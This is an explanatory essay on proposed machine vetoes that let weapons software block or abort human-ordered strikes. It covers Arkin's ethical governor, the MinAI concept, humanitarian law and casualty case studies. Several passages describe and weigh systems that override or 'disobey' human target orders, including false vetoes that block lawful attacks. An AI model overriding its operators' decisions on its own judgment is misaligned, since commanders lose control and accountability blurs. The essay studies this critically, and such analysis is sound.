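# Machine vetoes over human decisions to fire: error correction and responsibility

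## What a machine veto over a human targeting decision is

A machine veto is an automated check that stops or aborts an attack a human has ordered. It cannot start an attack. Suppose a pilot releases a guided bomb at a building that intelligence officers have marked as an enemy command post. As the bomb falls, its seeker (the camera or other sensor in the nose that steers it) detects a red cross on the roof that nobody in the planning room or the cockpit had noticed. Software in the bomb matches the shape to a stored list of things the bomb must not hit, discards the pilot's target and steers for an empty field.

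The case is invented, but it is based on a real proposal. Galliott and Scholz (2018), two researchers in Australian defence, asked in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* why weapons with advanced seekers could not recognise a Red Cross symbol and call off the strike. They use the name MinAI ("minimally-just" AI) for a weapon that only recognises protected persons and objects and refuses to hit them. Protected persons and objects are those the law of war forbids attacking, such as civilians, hospitals and surrendering soldiers.

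### How it differs from human control and from autonomous weapons

With a machine veto, a human decides to attack and a machine can stop the attack. Most public argument about AI in weapons concerns the reverse, in which a machine acts and a human can stop it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, sorts systems by the human's role. An in-the-loop weapon, such as a pistol, does nothing until a person acts. An on-the-loop weapon runs partly by itself while a person watches and can step in. An out-of-the-loop weapon, once switched on, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The entry notes that the difference between the last two is a matter of degree, since a commander can usually switch off a sentry gun but may be far too slow to prevent an attack. In all three types, any stopping is left to the human.

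A veto is also different from a weapon that picks its own targets. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) describes an autonomous weapon as a machine that selects and attacks targets based on sensor processing. The head of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General had urged states to agree a treaty on such weapons by 2026. In Galliott and Scholz's design, the bomb gets its target data from outside. The only decision it makes from its own sensor is not to attack, and it cannot search for another target.

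The best-known design in the field, the ethical governor, is partly a veto over a human decision. Designed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, it is a software module that tests a proposed lethal action against coded laws of war and rules of engagement. Arkin built it for robots that can attack without a human confirming each shot, so much of what it checks is the robot's own proposal. But according to his chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, the governor also requires an order that derives from a human commander, and it can block the attack even when there is such an order.

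### Where in an attack a check can act

An air strike involves several steps. Analysts find a possible target and collect information on it. Staff compare the location with the no-strike list, a military database of places that must not be attacked, and estimate how many civilians the strike would harm. A commander gives the order, a crew aims and releases the weapon, and it travels to the target. For a planned target, this can take days or weeks. In dynamic targeting, which means attacks on targets found during an operation, the same work has to be done in a very short time, and some of it tends to be skipped.

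The earliest check is a warning on a planner's screen before the order is given. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) proposes a shared network that would combine messages from aid organisations, radio beacons, civilian reports and image-recognition software, so that a commander sees a hospital or aid convoy on the map before deciding. A false alarm at this stage delays the decision while somebody looks again. The warning can only draw on what people or sensors have reported by then.

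A check can also act as a lock at the moment of release, preventing the launch system from releasing the weapon or the weapon from arming. The information is more recent by then, and since nothing has left the aircraft, the pilot can circle and take another look. Galliott and Scholz suggest a similar lock for small arms, a gun that an unauthorised user could not fire at people, although that lock would depend on who is shooting as well as on what the gun is aimed at.

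The last opportunity is an abort in flight, as with the bomb and the red cross. An abort can catch things that were not there during earlier checks. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. Checking the list of protected sites would not have prevented this, and neither would a careful look at release if the train was still out of view. But there are only seconds to decide on an abort, usually with nobody to consult, and a live bomb still has to come down somewhere. An abort also requires a weapon that can steer or disarm itself after launch, which an ordinary artillery shell cannot do.

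### Advice, blocks and hard stops

Machine checks vary in strength as well as timing. The weakest is advice, where the software displays a warning that the human can ignore. This is not strictly a veto, since the attack goes ahead unless a person changes their mind. A stronger check blocks the attack until a human overrides the refusal. The strongest is a hard stop, which the user cannot override, or can override only through a demanding procedure such as getting a second officer's consent.

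The timing of a veto affects its strength. A warning before the order leaves time for discussion, so designers can make it soft or hard. An abort in the last seconds of flight works as a hard stop almost regardless of what the designers intended, because no human has time to override it.

A commander would have good reason to care whether the AI in a weapon gives advice or can block an attack, but people who write about these systems do not always distinguish the two. Devitt and colleagues present their network as extra information that takes nothing away from human decisions, and say that humans can override the AI's recommendations, which describes advice. In an appendix to the same paper, on weapons with MinAI, the machine prohibits an attack the operator wanted, which is a block.

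Galliott and Scholz speak more bluntly of a weapon able to "disobey a target order". Their weapon reacts only to a protected object that is unexpected, so humans keep the final say over anything they knew about in advance. If planners already know about a clinic next to the target and have judged the attack lawful, their decision stands. Arkin's design instead lets a human override a refusal and records who accepted responsibility. Paul Hyman, a science writer, reported that the design would also send a message to military lawyers for review after the action, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal engagements.

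### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

A veto would enforce rules from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, sets out the three duties that matter most here, drawing on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. It also rules out indiscriminate attacks, such as those that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Combatants have some protection too, such as when they surrender, but the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it as much more limited.

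The duty is only partly a matter of recognising things, because an object can become a military objective through its use. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein points out that even a hospital or a church can become one if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and can then be lawfully attacked under certain conditions. A red cross on a roof is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that a building is protected. The lack of emblems is probably a bigger problem, because most civilians carry none and a check that looks for emblems will miss them.

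Critics of autonomous weapons have long argued that machines cannot reliably make this distinction. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that these critics misunderstand what the principle requires. A veto avoids part of this dispute because a human has already judged the target lawful, and the software only has to catch some of the cases where the human was wrong.

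Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. An attack may still kill civilians nearby, and the law permits this only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Machines are much less suited to making this judgement. A sensor might count people in a courtyard, but no sensor measures military advantage, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Devitt and colleagues call reasoning about proportionality a hard problem, and MinAI leaves it to the humans.

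Precautions in attack are the practical steps for carrying out the other two duties. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Quéguiner stresses that a commander who does everything feasible to verify a target has met that duty even if mistaken. But a commander who is in doubt must get more information before attacking, and bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* acknowledges that how far the duties reach in practice is still disputed in many cases.

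Article 57 also contains the duty closest to a machine veto. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The aid organisation Diakonia says parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates and must account for changes on the ground. A weapon with an automatic in-flight abort could stop the attack in the last seconds, even if no human had noticed the change.

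The article places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its sentence about cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must do it, so it doesn't seem to rule out a machine doing the cancelling. It is less clear whether a fact has "become apparent" if only the software in a falling bomb has registered it.

### Forbidding fire and ordering it

Supporters think a check that can only forbid an attack is much less troubling than a machine that decides to kill. Devitt and colleagues contrast a machine that makes "life" decisions with one that makes "life and death" decisions. Scholz and Galliott claim in *AI in Weapons*, an earlier conference version of the MinAI proposal, that such a weapon will never take active steps to harm protected persons or infrastructure. If the check fails to notice a red cross on a building (a missed veto), the bomb hits the building, as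 it would have with no check installed. By contrast, an autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone may kill a person whom no human had chosen to attack.

An appendix by Devitt and colleagues sets out eight combinations, based on whether the target is protected, whether the operator perceives it as protected, and whether the machine does. The attack happens only when operator and machine both take the target to be unprotected. The machine therefore changes the outcome in just two of the eight. In one, the target is protected and the machine recognises this but the operator does not, so the veto saves it. In the other, the target is lawful and the operator recognises this, but the machine wrongly takes it to be protected and blocks a lawful attack, which is called a false veto.

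That is a strong argument, but it leaves open how much harm a false veto can do. The table counts a false veto as a military objective not achieved, and the paper predicts that natural errors of this kind will be infrequent. But the objective may have been to silence a gun that was killing soldiers or civilians. If the machine diverts the bomb, the gun keeps firing, and people die because of something the machine did. Steering the bomb into a field could also kill a farmer there.

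The table also treats the operator's perception as fixed, so it can't show a pilot looking less carefully because they expect the bomb to catch mistakes. If this happens often enough, only the machine can stop some mistaken attacks that the pilot would once have avoided, and a missed veto can leave things worse than if the weapon had no veto. An enemy can also make mistaken vetoes more likely by painting red crosses on tanks.

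Another worry is that vetoing targets can become a way of choosing them. If a check blocks nine targets out of ten, it strongly affects who dies, even though a human gave every order. This hardly matters when the check covers only a short list of symbols and surrender signs. It matters more as the list grows towards the full law of war, as it does in Arkin's governor.

### The claims in dispute

The case for the veto is that it corrects human error. Arkin, in his UNODA chapter, expects that future machines could do better than soldiers in the confusion of battle, partly because they would not need to protect themselves, so they could hold fire when the target is uncertain, and because they would be free of fear and anger. In 2017 he described the field as in the very early stages of basic research and thought battlefield use was likely a decade or two away. Galliott and Scholz regard Arkin's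 approach as too ambitious and argue that their narrower check could save lives with technology that already exists.

Critics object that the veto shifts responsibility or adds failures of its own. They expect people to take less care when a machine checks their decisions. They also expect the software to fail in ways humans do not. *Warfare* lists hacking, bias and catastrophic bugs among the drawbacks of autonomous weapons, and all of these could affect a veto as well. Critics also fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to a wrong and no human can fairly be held responsible for it.

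On that last point, the veto is in a better position than an autonomous weapon, because a person ordered the strike. Devitt and colleagues insist that moral responsibility stays with humans and that a state must answer for its AI from end to end. Quéguiner observes that each link in a chain of targeting decisions has its own level of liability, so intelligence officers answer for unreliable information and commanders for negligent decisions. A machine veto adds a link with no person in it. If the bomb fails to recognise the red cross, the pilot can blame the machine's check while the engineers blame the order to strike.

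## The human errors a veto is meant to catch

A machine veto only helps if the people who order attacks make mistakes that a machine could detect. Some attacks on civilians are deliberate. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Russia and Syria intentionally attacked medical facilities. A force that wants to hit a hospital has no reason to install software that would stop it. Supporters of the veto have in mind forces that try to obey the law of war but still hit civilians.

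Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from Larry Lewis, a research director at CNA, a Virginia research organisation that has analysed civilian casualties for US and allied commanders.

### Two thousand incidents

CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, which Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski published in 2022, traces the method to research on friendly fire. After the US invaded Iraq in 2003, CNA analysts reconstructed cases in which American forces had fired on their own side. They used investigation reports, digital data from weapons and data links, and press accounts. In one case, the attack had also hit civilians. The pilot had linked a report about a threat to the wrong place on the ground, an error the analysts found only when they reconstructed the case. CNA then applied the same approach to civilian casualties.

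From late 2008, international forces in Afghanistan tracked incidents of civilian harm in a spreadsheet, at first to answer outside allegations. They eventually recorded the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. In 2009, CNA analysts looked for patterns in these records, along with operational files and information from the press and civil society groups. Later studies covered Iraq, Syria, Somalia and the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen, bringing the total to about 2,000 incidents.

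CNA's main finding was that commanders had misunderstood why civilians were dying. About half the time in Afghanistan, soldiers had mistaken farmers or families for fighters and aimed at them, which CNA calls misidentification. A more precise bomb doesn't prevent this kind of error. Commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a real target, and CNA blames that assumption for the continued rise in incidents between 2006 and 2008, when the forces in Afghanistan were trying to reduce civilian harm.

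CNA (2018), an earlier report by Lewis, likewise found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Both figures come from a war in which the enemy wore no uniform and soldiers often had to judge strangers at a distance. The share could be quite different in a war between regular armies.

Soldiers can misidentify civilians because of how they look or behave. In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. The soldiers had been attacked every day for a week, sometimes from near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed a girl and wounded four others, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass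 for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

In other cases the intelligence is sound but the military attaches it to the wrong person. For example, a drone may follow a fighter's car, then start following a civilian's similar car. CNA calls this misassociation and says it often happens because nobody keeps asking whether the target is still the same one.

The other main way civilians are harmed is by being near a real target. Most of the harm of this kind that CNA studied was also unexpected. Families hide in buildings that a crew believes are empty. Planners estimate the likely civilian toll days or weeks before a strike and have no standard way to check whether anything has changed since. People also walk or drive into the area at the last moment, which CNA ranks among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Drone operators are more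 likely to miss them when they zoom in on the target just before firing, because they lose sight of the surroundings. Some units in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding. The remaining cases involve weapons that miss or set off other explosions.

Devitt and colleagues, who include Lewis, attribute a few of the same incidents to a deliberate judgement that the military gain justified the civilian harm, and the vast majority to human error. That is about as favourable a starting point as supporters of a veto could hope for. But "human error" covers both a crew that fails to notice a hospital and a soldier who mistakes a child's sickle for a rifle, and catching those errors requires very different kinds of software.

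### What military records miss

These findings can be no more reliable than the records behind them. In *The Civilian Casualty Files*, for the New York Times, Khan (2021) analysed the Pentagon's casualty assessments together, which officials admitted they had never done, and her team visited more than 100 bombed sites. According to Reason's *Will America's Military Reckon with the Reckless Murders*, misidentification was recorded as a factor in only 4 percent of cases in the Pentagon's records but accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths at the sites the Times visited.

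Some strikes that harm civilians are never recorded as harmful. Khan and a colleague, Anand Gopal, had earlier spent 18 months checking coalition airstrikes on the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq. KCUR's *'New York Times' Reporter On The Investigation Into U.S. Airstrikes In Iraq* (2017) reports that they found one strike in five killed civilians, 31 times the rate the US had acknowledged. In PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*, Khan said that 20 of the 103 strikes they examined had harmed civilians, and that about half of those seemed to have no target nearby. This suggests bad intelligence, although investigators visiting long after a strike could miss a target that had moved.

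According to the Times article reprinted by Rise Up Times, the military sometimes rejected an allegation because no video of the strike existed. The article also attributes nearly a third of the civilian casualties that the military acknowledged to secondary explosions, which a check for protected people would do little to prevent. The official totals in the Department of War's annual report (2026) cover only casualties from weapons that US forces operated, so they leave out any that partner forces caused with their own weapons.

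A military's own files probably understate misidentification, because someone has to find out that the dead "fighters" were civilians, and the unit that fired has already concluded that they were not. CNA added outside information where it could, which may partly explain why its share is so much higher than the Pentagon's, though the two also cover different wars and kinds of force.

Another limit, more important for the veto, is that the CNA incidents are all cases in which something went wrong. They can show why civilians died, but not how often the same warning signs preceded lawful attacks, so nobody can tell from them how many lawful attacks a veto would block for each mistake it caught.

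### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian military. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

The official US investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found a series of mistakes. A sailor looked for the flight in a list of airline schedules and missed it. Another picked up a military identification signal, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the crew labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. The airliner's pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings. In the last minutes, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed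 it climbing.

Under stress, people bend new information to fit the situation they already expect, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment. Arkin uses the Vincennes as an example in his UNODA chapter and argues that engineers can build robots without this weakness.

At the moment of launch, software could have compared the crew's report of a diving fighter with the correct altitude, which was in the ship's computers, and blocked the missiles until someone explained the difference. But the false F-14 label was also in the system, and a check that gave it enough weight would have allowed the launch.

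The machine can also make the first mistake. In April 2003 a Patriot air-defence system in Iraq classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator, who had not been following the available data, switched the launchers to their firing mode, and they fired a few seconds later, killing the pilot. CNA points out in its 2018 report that an early-warning aircraft had already been reporting the jet as friendly. A veto using that aircraft's data could have prevented the launch, whereas one relying on the Patriot's own radar track would have repeated the error.

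### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The hospital belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which had given the military its location, and was on the no-strike list.

US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the gunship had taken off in a hurry to support troops on the ground, and its crew had not received the usual briefing or a chart of protected sites. Some of its communications equipment then failed. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved farther away, which made their targeting system less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of their intended target, the system pointed to an open field. They searched nearby for a building that matched the verbal description and settled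 on the hospital. Later they moved closer and the coordinates led to the correct building, but they still relied on the description.

About a minute before firing, the gunship's crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not realize that the coordinates matched a location on it. MSF began phoning the military about ten minutes into the attack, but the gunship kept firing for more than 15 minutes after that.

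Of the four cases, this one best supports a veto. A program at headquarters could have compared the coordinates with the list in well under a minute. A check on board the gunship would have been less certain to work, because it would have needed the data that never reached the crew. A check that looked for an emblem might also have failed. Devitt and colleagues say the hospital displayed a red crescent, while MSF described flags with its own logo on the roof. The attack took place at night, and a coloured sign may not stand out on the infrared sensors that many aircrews use.

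The Kunduz attack was a case of dynamic targeting, as were most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen that Devitt and colleagues discuss. An automatic comparison would help most in these hurried operations.

### The drone strike in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a car in a family's courtyard because officers believed the driver was about to bomb the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

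Operators had watched him for about eight hours, during which he drove to the office of his aid organisation. That visit could have shown them that he was harmless. According to CNA, it didn't because the US military considers whether a suspect has visited places it connects with a threat, but has no matching procedure for places that suggest a person is a civilian. In WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, Khan calls confirmation bias the leading reason for misidentification and mentions Kabul as an example. Analysts who are told that a car belongs to a bomber start to interpret its trips as preparation for an attack.

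Better cameras might have helped a little, since the Air Force's inspector general cited a lack of high-resolution video as one factor (Margulies, 2023, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). But long observation with good sensors does not guarantee a correct decision. In Afghanistan, drones caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, which CNA attributes to complicated chains of command and information that did not reach the right people.

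The inspector general also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, at least to someone looking for one. CNA's discussion of the case proposes using AI to detect people in such video, and this might have found the child and paused the strike. It would have addressed the failure to notice the family, but not the mistake about Ahmadi. The pause might not have saved anyone, because officers who expected a second bomb could well have overridden it. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and many Afghans at the airport three days earlier.

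### The school in Minab, 2026

In February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes it as a US strike that killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Gupta's *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026), an opinion article that draws on Reuters and the Washington Post, puts the death toll at 168.

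The cause of the strike is uncertain, despite the amount of commentary on it. According to the reports Gupta cites, American investigators believe that US forces were responsible, and the school was on a US target list. A preliminary Pentagon review concluded that an intelligence error about the location probably caused the strike. The full investigation was still going on in April.

The role of AI is also unclear. The US military used Maven, a system that suggests targets, supplies their coordinates and ranks them by importance. Maven ran partly on Anthropic's Claude model. Nobody has shown that Maven suggested the school as a target. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that it did, because the site had probably been on target lists for years. Gupta argues that officers give too much weight to the output of such systems. That may be true, but it is a general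 argument about how militaries work with AI, not a finding about Minab.

If the preliminary review is right, the mistake was in the data long before anyone prepared to fire. Checking the target against the no-strike list would have caught it only if the school was on the list. A seeker looking for a red cross probably wouldn't have found one on a school. A check during planning would have been more promising. CNA suggests software that compares the images behind an old estimate with recent ones and flags changes. Until the investigation explains the error, we can only guess whether recent images would have shown a school in use.

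### Stress and lack of sleep

In Kunduz and Kabul, people had the information they needed but did not use it. Supporters of the veto often attribute such lapses to stress and exhaustion, which do not affect software.

Experimental evidence on sleep supports this. Smith, Cooper, Merullo and colleagues (2019), in *Sleep restriction and cognitive load affect performance on a simulated marksmanship task*, limited active-duty soldiers to two hours of sleep in every 24 for three days. Each day the soldiers had to shoot at enemy targets in a simulator and signal to friendly ones. The rule for telling them apart was simple in the easier version of the task and took more mental effort in the harder one. The soldiers' aim stayed steady, but their reactions slowed, and in the harder version they became worse at telling friend from foe. They believed they were doing as well as before.

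That last result strengthens the case for a veto that intervenes without being asked, because a tired soldier who feels fine will not request a second opinion. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how many real casualties come from lack of sleep. Its simulated targets followed a fixed rule, but soldiers have no such rule for telling a farmer from an insurgent, and the participants were not under fire.

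In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a 27-hour firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours in, his men had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

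Ramos describes little doubt and writes that every input pointed in the same direction. He does not mention ignoring a warning or feeling too tired to think. His snipers and gunners had been through the same night, so their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. A machine that used different sensors would at least have been a more independent source.

Ramos accepts that an AI system that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines make the decision to kill, because close combat on the ground depends on judging what people intend. A child crouching at the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and in his view software that matches patterns cannot tell which. His argument is directed at autonomous weapons and is compatible with a check that can only forbid an attack. But it also implies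 that such a check could not reliably forbid a shot on the grounds that the child is not planting a bomb, since the software cannot tell.

Another way to reduce errors by tired people is to leave them fewer decisions. After an attack in 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, commanders in Afghanistan began doing more of the work before an operation. They studied what normal life in the area looked like and placed snipers in advance so that troops would not need to call in bombs. CNA found that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and continued to fall, and that missions and troops did not appear to suffer. The Pentagon later built on this approach in a programme to reduce civilian harm that began in 2022. It hired about 166 people for the programme, according to Lawfare. These measures show that a military can prevent many of the same errors without a veto, though they don't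 rule one out.

### From soldiers' attitudes to their conduct

Arkin's case for machines also includes a claim about ethics. His earlier work on robots in war relied on MHAT-IV, a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. In the survey, 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 17 percent thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

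Arkin infers that people in combat often fall short of the law of war, and that a robot that always follows its rules could do better. The survey numbers are disturbing, but they do not fully support his inference. Agreeing with a harsh statement on a questionnaire is different from acting on it, particularly for someone who has recently lost friends. When asked about their conduct, roughly one in ten respondents admitted to mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. The real figure may be higher, since people tend to under-report mistreatment.

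In the survey, troops with high levels of anger or heavy exposure to combat were more likely to report mistreating civilians. Anger may have led to the abuse, or units in the worst places may have had both more anger and more contact with hostile crowds. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these explanations.

Even if Arkin is right about the cause, a veto on weapons would prevent little of the conduct that these soldiers reported, because it cannot stop a soldier from kicking someone. The unwillingness to report others is more relevant, because Arkin also wants robots to monitor their human teammates and report violations, but reporting is a different function from blocking an attack. Most of the people who made the mistakes in CNA's files were not indifferent to civilians. In one case, helicopter pilots stopped firing as soon as they saw brightly coloured clothing and realised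 that there might be women among the people running away.

### Which errors a veto could reach

A veto is most likely to work when a target's protected status is already on record or visible to a sensor. Kunduz is the clearest example. Another kind of error is to see a sign of protection and explain it away. In 2003 two American pilots near Basra noticed orange on a line of vehicles and wondered whether it was the panel that allied forces use to identify themselves. Their controller told them there were no friendly forces in the area, so they decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. Software with the panel in its list would not have ruled it out because of what the controller said.

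In principle, a machine could also detect people who enter the area late, because it can watch the edges of the scene while the operator looks at the target. It could also catch some cases of misassociation, if software can detect that a drone is no longer following the same car. CNA recommends both uses, but mainly as alerts, which leave the decision with the people who have already made a mistake.

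The attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows why that could matter. Analysts watching drone video of three vehicles had reported children, but the drone crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground who were deciding whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. A block at the weapon would not have depended on someone relaying a message. However, it would have needed a rule that children in a vehicle are enough to stop an attack, and the law of war has no such rule.

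A civilian whom soldiers have wrongly judged hostile is much harder for a veto to save. Airwars reports that the US-led coalition killed at least seven civilians in Raqqa in December 2016 after watching their building for six hours and wrongly concluding that they had weapons and tactical vests. Software might recognise rifles better than people do, but someone without a visible rifle is not necessarily a civilian, and a veto that assumed so would block many lawful attacks. Another strike, in May 2017, was carried out because a vehicle was driving fast, and no sensor can detect that its driver is harmless.

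Some of these people might still survive if the machine delayed the decision to fire. CNA describes an attack helicopter whose crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. There was no urgency, so the crew moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. In such a case, a machine could help without being able to recognise a child, by requiring a second look when nobody is in immediate danger. CNA thinks AI may be able to prompt this kind of pause. The delay would have done less for the children in Kunar, where the soldiers believed they were about to be attacked.

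About half of the US-caused casualties in Afghanistan came from misidentification, so a veto that looked only for emblems and listed sites would probably have missed most of them. A check such as MinAI would also not block deliberate choices, since it responds only to protected people and objects that the planners did not expect.

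## How the proposed systems decide to block a strike

Designers of machine vetoes disagree about how much of the law of war a machine should apply. Arkin tried to code most of it into his ethical governor, including the weighing of civilian deaths against military gain. Galliott and Scholz's MinAI has only a short list of prohibitions and leaves everything else to humans. The Australian company Athena AI later turned some of their ideas into a product, but its software warns the operator instead of blocking the attack.

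### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech built a prototype of the governor in 2009 and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the parts of the robot that carry it out. If the action is lethal and breaks a rule, the governor cancels it.

Arkin calls each rule a constraint and stores it as a record with several fields. The type field marks it as a prohibition or an obligation. The origin field shows whether it comes from the law of war or from the rules of engagement, the limits that commanders set for a particular operation. A switch turns the rule on or off for the mission, and a classification helps the software order the rules. The record also includes a brief and a full description in ordinary language, which explain why the robot refused. The last field is a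 logical formula. Under the formula for protecting cultural property, the prohibition applies whenever the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

Rules from the law of war stay in memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two separate permissions. Rules of engagement change with the mission.

The governor also needs facts to apply the rules to. The robot's perception software assigns what it detects to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and gives each classification a certainty score. Operators set the required certainty before the mission. Each time the robot proposes an attack, the governor combines these results with map data and the mission orders to produce a new set of short statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".

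The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and someone has accepted responsibility. The robot must also have identified the target with enough certainty. The governor then tests every active prohibition, and a single match blocks the attack. If none matches, it permits the attack if at least one obligation applies, meaning a rule that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Otherwise, the robot holds its fire.

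If an attack passes these tests, the governor searches for the least harmful way to carry it out. It starts with the weapon most effective against the target and tries each release point from which that weapon would work. It discards any point that would break a prohibition. For the rest, it estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, combatants and friendly troops, and keeps the point with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

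A table defines "too high" according to the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. At 1 the governor accepts no collateral damage, at 2 a low level, at 3 and 4 a medium level, and at 5 any level. Arkin's team made up these values and the weapons' blast radii for the demonstration.

### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in a simulation in which an uncrewed aircraft patrolled two zones where it was permitted to attack. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. Its control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy target it identifies. The governor records that the target is inside the zone, identified, a gathering of troops and near a cultural landmark. Because the cemetery counts as a landmark, the formula in the cultural-property rule is true. The governor blocks the attack without evaluating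 the obligations or searching for a weapon, and reports which rule was responsible. The aircraft then continues its patrol.

Most people would probably approve of that result, but oddly, civilian mourners play no part in the refusal. The rule would protect the same soldiers in an empty cemetery, and a funeral in an open field would not trigger it. The rule is also broader than the law, which protects the cemetery but not every soldier standing near it. It has no exception for soldiers who fire mortars from among the graves, so the governor would issue a false veto in that case unless someone had switched the rule off.

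In another scenario, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and a rule of engagement requires the attack. The search rejects release points from which a guided bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

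Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Arkin's group with the first working program of this kind, but note that its case studies assume accurate identification and supply the information in advance. The two simulated scenarios therefore show that the logic runs as designed, but not how often a real aircraft would mistake a bus for a convoy.

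The same gap weakens a claim in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, which compares the cemetery scenario with Kunduz. The article states that an autonomous drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired at the hospital unless a human had overridden it. This is plausible if someone had loaded the hospital's coordinates. But the gunship's crew never received them, and a drone launched in a similar hurry might have lacked them too.

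### When a human proposes the attack

Arkin built the governor to restrain a robot's own proposals, so some of its steps would have to change if it were checking a human's order.

The obligation test is sensible for a robot because it prevents attacks that are merely permitted. But a human commander can lawfully choose an attack that no rule requires, and a governor that still required an obligation would block many such attacks. A designer could drop the test or count the commander's order as an obligation. Either way, only the prohibitions and the damage estimate would determine whether the governor blocked a strike.

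The governor's search for a weapon also goes beyond a veto if it replaces the pilot's bomb with a smaller missile and a different release point, because that changes the plan. To remain a veto, the governor would have to assess only the pilot's own choice and refuse it if the harm was too great. It could still show the pilot the less harmful option as advice. Dennis and Fisher see a general need for ethical software that can suggest another course of action as well as veto the one proposed.

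The check is more useful in one respect when a human proposes the attack. When the robot proposes it, the proposal and the check depend largely on the same perception software, so if the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the check will probably accept the mistake. A pilot makes that mistake independently of the software, so the check is more likely to catch it. The disadvantage is that the pilot may have information, perhaps from a radio call, that never reached the governor.

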